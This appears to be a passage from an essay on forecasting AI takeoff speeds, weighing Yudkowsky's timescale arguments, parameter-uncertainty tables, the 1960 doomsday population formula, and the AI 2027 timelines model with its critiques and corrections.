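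Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to the length of a takeoff. A week, which people find hard to believe is long enough for an AI to go from below human ability to far above it, is about 10^49 Planck times (the Planck time is roughly the shortest interval that current physics can describe). On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same space, the timescale on which humans live has no special position between the Planck time and the age of the universe. He therefore measured takeoff in steps of computation. He argued that if an AI on 2 GHz processors takes off at all, it will probably need fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the region between them "isn't all that wide a target".

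The arithmetic is right. A 2 GHz processor takes two billion steps a second, so 10^15 steps take 500,000 seconds, or about six days, and 10^19 steps take about 158 years. Yudkowsky added that a faster AI would overtake one that needed more than a century, which leaves only takeoffs of less than a week. He called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story", so it is fairer to treat it as an illustration than as his whole case.

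How narrow Yudkowsky's band looks depends on where the scale begins and ends. The band covers four powers of ten. There are about 61 between the Planck time and the age of the universe, so the band covers under 7 percent of that scale. But no AI can take off in less time than one operation takes. If the scale starts there, the band covers about 15 percent. If it runs from an hour to a thousand years, the band covers more than half.

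The answer also depends on whether one uses a logarithmic scale, for example when someone knows only that a takeoff would last between an hour and a thousand years.

| Probability spread evenly over | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| the length of the takeoff | 0.002% | 15.8% | 84.2% |
| the logarithm of its length | 30.9% | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| its speed (1 divided by its length) | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

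All three rows start from the same ignorance. Yudkowsky's choice of the logarithm has the advantage of giving the same answer whether people think in terms of length or speed. But it still needs end points, and in this table it puts most of the probability inside the band he considered a small target.

### Evidence about the human timescale

Treating every outcome as equally likely works for a lottery because the machine gives every combination of balls the same chance. Nobody knows of a mechanism that does the same for takeoff lengths. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised a related objection to his reasoning about the space of possible minds, which was that drawing such a space doesn't show which minds anyone could build out of atoms.

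People also know a good deal about how long AI research takes. As Ord noted, improving the main training process takes months. If a takeoff needed five rounds of improvement at three months each, it would last 15 months, or about 8 × 10^16 operations. That is close to the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. To finish in six days, an AI would need either rounds lasting hours or an enormous gain from a single round.

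The human timescale is special, at least early in a takeoff, because people still approve experiments, build chip factories and decide how long training runs last. This reason gets weaker as AI takes over more of the work. The claim that a faster AI would overtake a slow one holds if the slow AI is poorly designed, but not if every AI has to wait for the same chips.

Forecasters who start from research inputs tend to predict takeoff times inside the band. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance to a takeoff of less than a year and about 60 percent to one of less than five years. A summary of his report, posted on LessWrong under the essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, gives a median of 2.9 years and an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson measures from the point where AI could readily do 20 percent of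 cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them, so his takeoff may start earlier than Yudkowsky's. Even so, his 80 percent interval lies wholly between six days and 158 years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that takeoff is unlikely to fall in that range.

Yudkowsky made another version of the argument, without mentioning Planck times, in *Hard Takeoff*, also from 2008. He held that a process which feeds back into itself should either stall or grow explosively, and that only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would let it pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole". He also thought nobody could predict the path of a takeoff mathematically. A commenter asked whether he shouldn't then say that he didn't know what would happen, in which case he couldn't call a slow takeoff unlikely either.

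Yudkowsky replied that these were different problems, since someone can estimate the size of the keyhole that the asteroid Apophis would have to pass through to hit Earth without predicting exactly where Apophis will go. He is right that a forecast of this kind doesn't require a full trajectory. But astronomers can use observations and laws of motion to estimate how likely Apophis is to pass through each region of space. A keyhole in a growth model has no definite size until someone chooses the parameters and a scale for each. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* cites a model with an extra parameter, where takeoff is continuous for a large range of that parameter's values.

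In a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky named the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much an AI gains by using its improvements to improve itself further. That is close to what r measures, and people can look for evidence about it.

### One range and three probabilities

The same problem with scales affects r. Suppose researchers know only that r lies between 0.45 and 2.52. These limits come from Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for the efficiency return. They are only an illustration here, because he did not treat all values between them as equally likely.

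| Probability spread evenly over | What the quantity measures | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r | doublings of AI efficiency per doubling of research effort | 73% |
| log r | the same, but a rise from 0.5 to 1 counts as much as one from 1 to 2 | 54% |
| 1/r | doublings of research effort per doubling of AI efficiency | 33% |

In the top row, 1.52 of the range's total length of 2.07 lies above 1. In the bottom row, 1/r runs from about 0.40 to 2.22, and only a third of that range is below 1, as an explosion requires.

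The quantities r and 1/r describe the same fact, much as miles per gallon and gallons per mile do. Yet a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over r would give odds of nearly three to one in favor of an explosion, while another with the same information who spreads it evenly over 1/r would give two to one against. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of r removes this conflict, but the result still depends on the end points of the range. Raising the upper limit from 2.52 to 4, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, raises the probability of an explosion from 54 to 63 percent.

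Modellers can't avoid such choices. Tadepalli's simulation has six inputs. He gave two a uniform distribution, two a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale, and two a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A measurement with a margin of error helps to justify the distribution's shape, but if the modeller has only a plausible range, the shape is a further assumption that readers need to see.

### Saying nothing and expecting nothing

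Other scales can give figures outside the range of these conflicting ones. Spreading probability evenly over the fifth power of r, for example, would put the chance of an explosion at 99 percent. Nobody has a reason to think about research returns in fifth powers, but rejecting that scale takes a judgment about which scales are sensible, and ignorance alone can't supply it. The conflict between the figures therefore doesn't prove that nothing can be said about an explosion.

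Some statements still hold for every value in the range. In Li and colleagues' illustration, efficiency starts by doubling every 4.5 months, and β, the fishing-out parameter, is 1.01. If r in their equation is 0.45, the lowest value in the range, growth slows from the start and there is no explosion, but efficiency still rises about 26-fold in five years. Any higher r gives a larger rise. A forecaster who accepted the equation and the starting pace could therefore predict at least a 26-fold rise without knowing where in the range r lies. The forecast also depends on other assumptions, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could lower that figure.

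The 26-fold rise also counts against the conclusion that nothing dramatic will happen, because it comes from the value least favourable to growth. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a more careful sceptical case. It correctly points out that the mathematics doesn't make an explosion inevitable once AI approaches human ability, and that progress could accelerate for a time and then peter out. But it also forecasts that the feedback loop probably won't be explosive, which requires evidence that returns are too low or that something will hold research back. The absence of proof that r is above 1 isn't such evidence, just as ignorance about a danger, in Alexander's argument against Cowen, is no reason to think it small. Even the row of the table that most favours the sceptic gives a one-in-three chance that r is above the threshold.

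### Two clusters of outcomes

Uncertainty about most parameters spreads a forecast around a central outcome. Uncertainty about r can instead split the forecast between two outcomes, because values well above 1 lead to an explosion fairly soon, while values below 1 never lead to one.

Li and colleagues work through a case in which r has a 90 percent interval from 0.727 to 2.094, so that the chance of its being above 1 is 74 percent. Their formula gives these chances for the date at which the model reaches infinity:

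| Time until the model reaches infinity | Chance |
|---|---|
| less than 2 years | 47% |
| 2 to 10 years | 22% |
| more than 10 years | 5% |
| never | 26% |

The median is a little over two years, but the chance of an explosion in the third year is about 9 percent. A government that prepared for one in that year would be too late in nearly half the cases, and in nearly a third it would see no explosion within a decade.

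Some outcomes fall between the clusters, because an r only slightly above 1 can mean a long wait. Given that r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years. The average wait is infinite, because values of r close enough to 1 produce delays of any length, so it is even less useful than the median. Li and colleagues stress that the numbers illustrate their mathematics and don't forecast AI development.

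A more detailed model gives a similar spread. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports simulations whose outcomes range from superintelligence within months of AI matching the best human researchers to an intelligence explosion that fizzles until more computing power arrives. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who built the model, there is a 26 percent chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance that it takes under three. The median is more than three years, so reporting only the median would leave out the one-in-four chance of a takeoff lasting less than one.

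### What a forecaster can report

A forecaster can give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The three ways of spreading r give a range of 33 to 73 percent, but that range holds only if AI labour can readily replace computing power (σ above 1). If σ is 1 or lower, Whitfill and Wu's conditions can rule out an explosion for every r in the range. If the forecaster puts the chance that σ is above 1 anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, and treats σ as independent of r, the chance of an explosion is between about 8 and 55 percent.

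Conditional forecasts lose less information. "If σ is above 1 and r is 1.4, expect this" lets readers who disagree about r put in their own value. The *AI Futures* forecasters say that only some of their parameter values have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses, and they let visitors to their website change the values. They still think a model is worth having because it exposes assumptions that would otherwise stay in their heads. They also publish their adjustments, so readers can see how much of a forecast comes from judgment outside the model. Lifland, for example, raised his chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware production and the wider economy.

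Forecasters can also say which measurement would help most. In Tadepalli's simulation, it was the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Better data would also reduce the problem of scales. If researchers could narrow r to between 0.9 and 1.6, the three ways of spreading probability would give 86, 82 and 77 percent, a gap of 9 points instead of 40.

Even if we knew the parameters exactly, we would still have some uncertainty about the date. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random times. If each one doubles efficiency, the typical error in forecasting the time left is about 37 percent of the expected time left, however close the explosion is. They calculate that a response that takes twelve months to prepare has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. Their own illustration begins with an expected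 doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late to have that chance.

### Decisions under a wide range

A range as wide as 8 to 55 percent can still settle some decisions, depending on the costs, as with the tournament's estimates of extinction risk. Suppose a precaution does good only if there is an explosion. If it would then prevent losses of twenty times its cost, it is worth taking whenever the chance of an explosion is above 5 percent, which is true across the whole range. If it would prevent losses of only one and a half times its cost, the chance must be above 67 percent, so it is not worth taking anywhere in the range. If it would prevent losses of four times its cost, the threshold is 25 percent, which falls inside the range, so the decision remains unsettled. A critic can object that the range guides no decision because it covers everything from a remote risk to a likely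 event, but this is true only of precautions of this last sort, where better measurements would be most valuable.

Planners can also look for measures that work in both clusters. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander explains why slow and fast takeoffs call for different plans. A slow takeoff leaves time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to get governments involved, although nobody controls the outcome because so many competing companies and countries affect it. A fast takeoff comes with little warning. A government that plans to wait for clear signs is therefore relying on a slow takeoff. Preparing early would give it measures to use in either case.

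Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this to laws and institutions. It argues that an explosion would leave no time for long deliberation or trial and error, so it calls for work to begin beforehand on questions such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Preparing early is also risky, because people may write rules for AI systems that turn out to be quite different from the ones they imagined.

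In Tadepalli's model, a cap that kept the efficiency return at or below 1 would prevent an explosion however fast AI learned to do new research tasks, so a regulator wouldn't need to know how fast that was. But how much the cap would have to lower the return depends heavily on how high the return is. The necessary cut would be about 6 percent at Tadepalli's central estimate, about 60 percent at the top of his interval, and zero at the bottom.

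## How two such forecasts have fared

Two forecasts of growth to infinity are old enough to compare with events. One is a 1960 forecast of world population based on closely measured parameters. The other is the model that accompanied the scenario AI 2027, and its authors had to guess many of the parameters.

### The population forecast of 1960

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that humans are an exception because they can communicate. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They thought a larger human population could form a stronger coalition against nature, so its growth rate should rise with its size. Their equation, where N is the number of people, is

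dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the standard growth equation with p equal to 1 + 1/k. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got a k of 0.990 with a margin of error of 0.009. That makes p about 2.01, almost the same as in Bostrom's explosive case. The solution is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The bracket reaches zero 87 percent of the way through 2026, on Friday 13 November, and N becomes infinite. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

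The formula typically missed the population estimates by about 7 percent, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates. It also shows a simpler forecast, in which the population starts at 3 billion in 1960 and grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the rate at the time.

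| Year | 1960 formula | Steady 2 percent growth | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.6 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 9.8 billion | 7.9 billion |

In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The actual number is about 8.3 billion.

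For more than thirty years, though, population was above the curve that led to infinity. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. A plot in *End of the world in 2026?* shows that it fell behind only around 2000. Anyone who judged the forecast by the number of people would have thought it was doing well for half of its life.

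The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the population did. The formula implied growth of 1.9 percent a year in 1975 and 2.7 percent in 1990. The actual rate was lower than the formula's by the late 1970s and was under 2 percent in 1990. The population was still above the predicted level in 1990 only because it had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s.

### Why a good fit failed

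The 1960 paper was right about food. It argued that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves and would do so for at least three more generations, so their descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". But births fell from an average of about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two now. Richer families chose to have fewer children, as in Kremer's fuller model.

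*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to the model's lack of any limit on resources. This explanation is doubtful, since population growth slowed while food supplies were still rising. A critic who predicted in 1960 that a food shortage would slow population growth would have been right about the slowdown but wrong about its cause.

Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed averting the outcome they forecast with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Birth rates and family sizes later fell by close to that much, mostly without compulsion, though China's one-child policy is the obvious exception.

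The forecast was also conditional, since the paper's subtitle predicts an infinite population if growth continues as it had over the previous two thousand years. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite. Falling birth rates therefore refute only an unconditional version of the forecast. Social media users have still revived the date as a prophecy, and LatestLY's *End of the World on Friday, November 13, 2026?* reports scientists' reply that the paper was a warning about unsustainable growth.

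This forecast failed because its equation described a process that was about to change. Two of the four complaints in the parameter critique, that the values are implausible and that they lack support, do not explain the failure. The exponent came from data, with a margin of error of about 0.01 for p, and more accurate censuses would not have made the forecast correct. Besides a well-measured parameter, a forecast needs a reason to think that the same process will continue.

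The complaint about overclaiming fits better. The paper said that reaching the date meant extrapolating only 4 percent beyond the last observation, which is true in calendar years counted from the time of Christ. But by the formula, population doubled fewer than five times over the observed years, from about 95 million to 2.7 billion, and the forecast covered every doubling after that.

The evidence may have been even weaker. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined the claim with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that population first grew exponentially, on a timescale of about 3,000 years, and began to follow the hyperbolic pattern only around 1700. Extrapolating that pattern gives a singularity in 2030, close to the original date. But population rose about fivefold between 1700 and 1958, so the pattern had held for little more than two doublings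 when von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated it to infinity.

The margin of 5.5 years also accounted only for the scatter in the data, not for the chance that the equation was wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and suggests that a date of 2100 with k at 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

The case can't show that forecasts of an AI explosion will fail in the same way. People had fewer children as they got richer, but this doesn't apply to copies of an AI system. The people who own the computers could decide to slow down, or some other part of the feedback loop could fail, but the history of birth rates gives no estimate of how likely either is.

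### The timelines model of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows within the year. Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group thought there were no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

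The authors chose the date in AI 2027 before they built the model. One of them later recalled that they first based it on his own median, which rested on general arguments about training and a very crude version of one of the later models. His median moved to 2028 while they were writing, but according to a comment under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, it was by then too late to delay the whole story by a year. The authors explained in a front-page footnote that the scenario showed roughly their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

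The simpler of the two published models extends METR's time horizons, measured here at an 80 percent success rate, from 15 minutes to the length needed for a superhuman coder. Lifland's central estimate of that length was ten years of human work, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks.

The model gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, 45 percent to faster-than-exponential growth and 10 percent to something slower. In the faster option, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes a fraction d of the time of its predecessor, all the doublings together take

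t₁ + t₁d + t₁d² + … = t₁/(1 − d)

If the first doubling takes 4 months and d is 0.9, the result is 4/0.1, or 40 months. The table also shows when the horizon reaches two finite levels, with a month of work counted as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

| Each doubling takes | One month of work | Ten years of work | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time than the last | month 25 | month 33 | month 40 |
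| 5 percent less | month 31 | month 45 | month 80 |
| the same time | month 38 | month 65 | never |

Critics are right that the date when the forecast reaches infinity is extremely sensitive to the shrinkage, but the dates that mattered for it are less sensitive. Raising the shrinkage from zero to 10 percent halves the wait for a ten-year horizon and shortens the wait for a one-month horizon by a third.

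These values aren't extreme for the growth equation. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the growth exponent is about 1.15, and if it takes 5 percent less, the exponent is about 1.07. In the population formula, each doubling took 50 percent less time. But even a mild value needs evidence, and the forecasters had little data that could distinguish 10 percent from 5 percent or zero.

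### The critique and the corrections

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The forecasters answered in detail in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and gave the same amount to another critic, Peter Johnson.

titotal's main target was the faster-than-exponential option. The formula t₁/(1 − d) doesn't contain the starting horizon. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks, if both began with the same doubling time.

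The forecasters replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. If doublings get quicker as AI gets more capable, a much less capable system should start with a much slower doubling. This is a good answer. On their rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon is about 36 doublings behind, so its first doubling would take over 14 years and its horizon would become infinite in about 145 years.

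They had two reasons for expecting acceleration. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon when measured against people. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, long tasks depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project should need to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge.

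Neither argument gives a value for d. The first also doesn't establish when the acceleration starts, since growth could stay nearly exponential until close to the end. Lifland tested the second by estimating how hard successive doublings would be and only then checking what his estimates implied. He concluded that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. The forecasters still thought they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45 percent, and they chose a central d of 0.92 for their next model.

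titotal also ran the model backwards. AI already speeds up AI research a little, and the model multiplied the pace of progress accordingly, from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. For earlier years the code gave multipliers below 1, as if the first AI tools had slowed researchers down. The forecasters traced this to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code used a multiplier of 3.06 where they had intended 1.87. Correcting it moved the median date back by nine months.

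With the other corrections and improvements, the median date from Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. A programming error moved the forecast by most of a year, and no reader could have found it through the parameter critique, which is about whether the chosen numbers are reasonable.

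titotal complained that the charts and simulations made the work appear more rigorous than it was. One widely shared graph of rising time horizons did not come from the model. The forecasters apologised for that and found that the graph also had a bug. They denied misleading anyone about their certainty, since they had written on their front page that predicting superhuman AI in 2027 was an impossible task. But the timelines forecast itself had no such warning until they added one saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

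Another critic objected that the whole project assumed a software intelligence explosion. One of the forecasters replied that a substantial share of the simulations contain no such explosion, and that in the slowest tenth superintelligence does not arrive before 2100. Users can also enter their own values and get a probability below 50 percent. These points answer the critic's objection, but not that of a commenter who thought that the basic assumptions decide the result and that testing them would therefore be worth more than adjusting ranges.

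### What METR's data can settle

The forecasters and titotal agree that many curves fit the record of time horizons. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that were nearly identical over the period with data. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters said that this part of the critique would have fit on their own blog.

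In METR's method, analysts fit a curve for each AI model relating the model's chance of completing a task to how long the task takes people, and read off the length at which the chance is 50 percent. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of those lengths, plotted against the models' release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the same data with a method from educational testing that lets tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people equally long. It then fits four different curves to the growth of AI ability, and all four fit about equally well. The table gives their average forecasts for a 50 percent horizon.

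| Shape of growth | One month of work | 125 years of work | 95 percent interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law (accelerating) | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | not applicable |

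A fifth curve had a finite-time singularity, and fitting it to the data left the probable date of the singularity almost exactly where the analyst's prior had put it. The data therefore contain almost no information about that date. This strongly supports the complaint that singularity dates lack evidence, but it equally undermines critics who cite the same data to show that growth is merely exponential or about to level off.

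An earlier post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, proposed that the horizon equals A/(t₁ − t)^q, where t₁ is now the date of the singularity. This has the same form as the 1960 population formula. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than…*, a reply, found an error in the calculation and concluded that an exponential fits better. On a common measure of error, the exponential scored 0.107 and the hyperbola 0.141, where lower is better. The hyperbola's proponent accepted the correction and put it at the top of the original post. Those fits used data only up to GPT-5, in August 2025, and the later reanalysis could not distinguish exponential from accelerating growth.

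METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake in the measurements. Correcting it lowered the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. Because the correction mostly affects the latest points, it also changes how much the curve seems to bend upwards, which is the point in dispute.

Long tasks are the hardest to measure because people rarely do them. In a comment on the reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR had estimated the rest. The statistician recalled being told that, where METR had both figures, only 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

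The 80 percent horizons that AI 2027 used are less certain than the 50 percent ones. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when AI 2027 appeared, at about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gives about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because the hard tasks lower the success rate. The statistician's own model gave recent systems about twice METR's figures. Despite this wide disagreement about the starting point, switching from average to random tasks delays the reanalysis's forecasts by only about ten to twenty months.

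Analysts also disagree about what to measure. METR holds AI to the same success rate at every task length, but people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with human reliability at each length. It argues that growth of time horizons to infinity has little support so far on METR's measure but more on the human-relative one. One such calculation, in the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gave a horizon of over 800,000 years. A commenter replied that unless Claude was already a superhuman coder, the model used in the calculation had the wrong parameters or was wrong altogether.

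*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares time horizons, which curve upwards, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises roughly linearly over the same period. If time horizons measured ability on a true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. The forecasters likewise expect the time horizon to accelerate and the index to rise steadily with effective computing power, unless AI speeds up the research. An explosive curve on one measure is therefore weak evidence of an explosion in ability.

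### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise. The objection was to people making serious life decisions because of one, which titotal had seen happen after AI 2027. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and offered no rival forecast.

The forecasters answered that people can't avoid relying on some view of the dates. Someone who pays for law school is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, whether or not they put a number on it. The forecasters said the real alternative to modelling is "vibes", and they thought a model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. They compared their work to the American military's war games over Taiwan, which prepare people for a war without predicting its course. They added that "robust to extreme uncertainty" is hard advice to follow without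 some idea of which outcomes are likely.

One of titotal's readers replied that a formal model can be worse than none and gave two examples. The economist Paul Samuelson forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and a paper on government debt helped justify austerity in Europe until other researchers found a spreadsheet error. In both cases, the numbers gave a mistaken view more authority than it would have had as an opinion.

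AI 2027 provides a small test of whether explicit models improve on intuition. When it appeared, the two models gave Lifland medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his overall judgment was 2030 because he expected factors outside the models to cause delay. After the corrections, the simpler model gave November 2029. His judgment had been closer to that date than the model's original estimate was, so at first intuition improved on the model.

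A better argument for the forecasters is that they had published their code and offered money to anyone who found errors. Within months, outsiders had found a fault that nobody could have found in an unexplained hunch. This is a good reason to publish rough models, and also to wait until other people have checked a new one before relying on it.

### The record since publication

The forecasters have also compared AI 2027 with actual events, first estimating that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and later at about 75 percent. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace it would arrive around March 2028, and at 75 percent around November 2027. These dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because most of the scenario's acceleration comes late.

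Their expectations have moved in both directions. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a median of 2028 for the superhuman coder. In a new model at the end of that year, he put a similar milestone in late 2029. That milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because they switched to METR's revised time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again.

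A new edition of one data set helped move the median by more than a year in about three months, so the forecast is as sensitive to its inputs as critics say. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these forecasters publish their reasons. But a reader who takes only the current median should expect it to move again by a similar amount.

The grades also cover only the early part of the scenario, where rival theories predict much the same thing. Progress at 75 percent of a fast pace is compatible with a somewhat late explosion, with steady exponential growth, and with a curve that is about to level off. AI 2027 differs from its rivals mainly in its predictions for what happens once AI does most of the research, and as of October 2026 it is too early to grade those predictions.

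If no company has a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, the scenario's date will have been wrong. That would be little evidence against the corrected model, however, because it gave this outcome a chance of about 70 percent.
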